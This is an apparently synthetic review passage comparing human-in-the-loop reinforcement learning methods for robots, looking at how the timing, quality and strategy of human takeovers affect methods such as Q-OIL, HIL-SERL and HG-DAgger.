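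In the earlier comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, the margin method failed when the prior data included random play, but the uniform update did not. That result fits this reasoning, although the comparison didn't involve takeovers. According to *BEE*, a version that imitated corrections directly did poorly because the corrections were inconsistent, but the paper did not test a version that used the same corrections only as experience for the critic.

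Collecting more corrections doesn't help if the human's corrections are consistently mediocre. If the supervisor always brakes at A, the average correction is still braking after a thousand of them. An imitation term keeps pulling the car towards braking, while a uniform update lets it switch to steering once it has tried steering. RLIF did well with weak experts whose takeovers were well timed, but the quality tiers described below test the effect of consistently mediocre corrections more directly.

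A late correction may contain excellent actions. If the supervisor could have slowed down at P but reacts only later, at A, a car trained with a hybrid loss learns how to handle the emergency but sees no example of how to avoid it. With a uniform update, the car can learn to slow down at P, provided the critic doesn't overvalue driving fast there because the human later rescued the car.

A delay also has an advantage for the critic, because the robot stays in control longer and records the results of its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every minor mistake made training less efficient and left the policy too reliant on assistance. RLIF's simulations varied the timing of takeovers, but RLIF's reward depends on that timing, so the results don't show how much a delay harms training with a hybrid loss or an ordinary uniform update.

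Good corrections can still cause trouble if they follow a different strategy from the robot's. If the car has learned to pass an obstacle on the right and the supervisor steers left, a cloning term can again average the two and drive the car into the obstacle. A uniform update keeps separate values for going left and going right, and the car can choose either, although the critic needs enough data on the left-hand route to estimate its value accurately.

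Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their reference critic rated the final policies' actions above the human ones. Since both the policies and the humans succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, the team thinks a difference in strategy explains the ratings. However, the reference policy and the participants' robots learned with closely related algorithms, so they may have settled on similar strategies. If so, the critic could have undervalued the human's strategy only because it was unfamiliar. Testing this would require two supervisors who succeed equally often with different strategies.

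A takeover can also do worse than leaving the robot alone. If the car is about to steer at A and the supervisor brakes instead, the return falls by 0.3. A strong imitation term can then teach the car to brake there rather than steer. With a uniform update, the car still steers at A if it has already learned the value of steering, but it has one less attempt at steering to learn from.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from pure imitation. The humanoid in *ROVE* got worse by copying its operators' corrections, and it often hesitated much as they had. Mo and colleagues tested SiLRI and their own method, OHP-RL, with operators who retreated to a safe area. SiLRI's success rate stayed low for a long time, rose sharply and then fell again, while OHP-RL's improved more steadily. Both methods pull the actor towards the human's actions, so this experiment doesn't show how well a uniform update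 would work with retreating operators.

### Simulated helpers of different quality

The broadest controlled test uses trained policies as the helpers. Teegavarapu and colleagues saved policies at different stages of training and sorted them into four tiers. The table shows how often each tier succeeded at lifting a cube, moving a can and placing a square nut on a peg.

| Tier | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
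|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% | 71% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% | 81% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the robot three times with each tier and averaged the results over the tasks. With perfect helpers, most methods quickly reached a high success rate, and methods based on imitation, such as HG-DAgger, were competitive. With weaker helpers, all the methods did worse, but Q-OIL, which adds a small bonus to human steps, declined the least. Its lead was largest with the weakest helpers.

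Even without its cloning term, Q-OIL still beat the other methods, including a version with cloning but no bonus. This suggests that the bonus did more than the cloning term to make Q-OIL robust.

The tiers are only a rough measure of takeover quality because they are based on how often a helper completes the whole task alone, not how well it recovers from another policy's mistakes. They also aren't comparable across tasks, since the "high" helper for lifting succeeds less often than the "medium" helper for the can.

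These helpers probably also make different errors from humans. A half-trained policy makes the mistakes of a reinforcement learner, perhaps while following the same strategy that the robot will later adopt. Unlike a person, it doesn't hesitate while getting used to the controls. The tiers therefore test mediocre and partly random help, but not help that comes late or follows a different strategy.

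### A skilled and an unskilled operator

Zhao and colleagues varied human skill directly. Two people supervised a robot arm as it learned to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps to complete the task, and the unskilled one averaged 125.

After 50 to 60 minutes of training, SiLRI's success rate was steady at about 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end of the hour, but the lower end of its range fell to 40%. This is consistent with imitation depending more on the operator than a method that also learns from rewards does.

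The range for each method comes from only two training runs, one per operator, so any difference between the runs could be due to skill, luck or both. The skilled operator also knew better when to step in, so the experiment changed the timing of takeovers and the quality of control together. The number of steps reflects speed more than judgement.

The comparison supports adding rewards to imitation, but it also leaves out HIL-SERL, so it can't show whether a uniform update would have been less sensitive to the operator than SiLRI's hybrid loss.

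### Four real supervisors and six methods

Teegavarapu and colleagues did include a uniform update in their tests with real people. Four supervisors each used six methods to train a simulated robot to lift a cube and to move a can, for 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without cloning, cloning combined with reinforcement learning, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Runs lasted 8,000 steps for the cube and 12,000 for the can.

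Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other groups' methods. HG-DAgger learned something useful but did worse than Q-OIL, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted steps. On the longer task, with episodes of about 400 steps, Q-OIL's cloning term made learning faster and less variable. So imitation helped with imperfect human corrections, at least when its weight was small and training was short.

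The researchers then tried Q-OIL on real two-armed robots. They froze a large pre-trained model and trained a small policy to adjust its actions. The tasks were to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. They compared Q-OIL with cloning plus reinforcement learning, the strongest of the earlier baselines.

| | Cloning plus reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
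|---|---|---|
| Bag task completed | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 attempts |
| Coffee task completed | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts |
| Steps under human control, bag | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Steps under human control, coffee | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods did far better than the pre-trained model alone on the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. They differed on the harder second part, where Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the bonus made the robot explore around the human's corrections.

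Q-OIL without its bonus is the same as cloning plus reinforcement learning. Both columns therefore use a hybrid loss, so the comparison measures the effect of the bonus and doesn't show whether imitation is better than a uniform update. The gap on the bag task is too large to be explained by luck in the 30 attempts, but another training run might have produced a different policy. The gap on the coffee task could be chance, because each method had only ten attempts.

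### Why the ranking changes with the simulated human

Real supervisors are slow and expensive, so many researchers use simulated ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether this changes which method looks best. They repeated the six-method comparison with three rules for when a simulated human steps in:

- One rule responds to lost progress. With the settings that fitted the human data best, it steps in about 60% of the time when the estimated value has dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps.
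- Another responds to how bad the robot's current action is.
- The last takes over at random, as often as people did.

The ranking of the methods changed with the takeover rule. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random than when bad actions triggered them, and the bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger.

The researchers don't test why, but how the methods learn suggests an explanation. A helper that reacts to each bad action supplies corrections where the robot's choices are worst, and those corrections are useful examples to copy. The helper also replaces many bad actions before their results appear, so the critic learns less about them. Random takeovers leave more mistakes uninterrupted and spread the human's actions over more kinds of states. This suits a uniform update, but it gives HG-DAgger many corrections that the robot didn't need.

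AWAC's fast start on the easier tasks in the GAINS experiments probably depended on the quality of the simulated helpers, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to recover from disturbances. Weaker helpers might have reversed that result.

Only the progress-based rule ranked all six methods in the same order as the real supervisors did. If every order were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in 720. The match is good evidence that this rule is more realistic than the other two, but the human ranking is uncertain because it rests on eight runs per method. Two of the six methods are also versions of Q-OIL. The simulated success rates could still be wrong even though the order matches.

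### Few operators, short training and home advantage

When a study has few operators, one person's habits can shape the result. In the Q-OIL comparison, four supervisors produced all 48 runs, so the runs aren't independent samples of human behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues used just one supervisor to compare methods on three further tasks with a real single-armed robot. People also get better with practice, so the methods an operator supervises later may get better help.

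Short training favours methods that learn quickly at first. At 400 steps per episode, 12,000 steps allow only 30 full-length attempts. HIL-SERL's failure in that time shows that it learned slowly from these corrections, but doesn't show that it would have ended up worse. In SiLRI's bin experiment, the robot without an imitation term caught up later.

In *BEE*, RL Token succeeded at the critical part of phone charging 58.3% of the time, compared with 100% for BEE with the same amount of practice data. With about three times as much data, RL Token reached 96.7%, so most of the original gap came from RL Token learning more slowly. Learning speed still matters on a real robot, because every attempt takes up the operator's time and wears out the hardware.

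Most of these comparisons also come from the developers of one of the methods. They know best how to tune their own system, and they tend to choose tasks that show the problem it was designed for. For example, a method built for poor corrections will look better on tasks where people struggle with the controls. A small lead over a rival method is therefore hard to interpret, even if the results are correct.

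Two teams compared HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL without having developed either, which avoids this home advantage, but their results conflict. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, HG-DAgger matched HIL-SERL at closing a bin and beat it on the three other tasks tested after training. In those by Mo and colleagues, HIL-SERL did better, succeeding 98% of the time at pressing a bell, 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag, compared with 64%, 26% and 12% for HG-DAgger. The tasks, operators and training conditions all differed between the laboratories, so the results can't show which difference reversed the order. To find out, several operators would have to supervise both methods on the same tasks for long enough that a slow start didn't decide the outcome.
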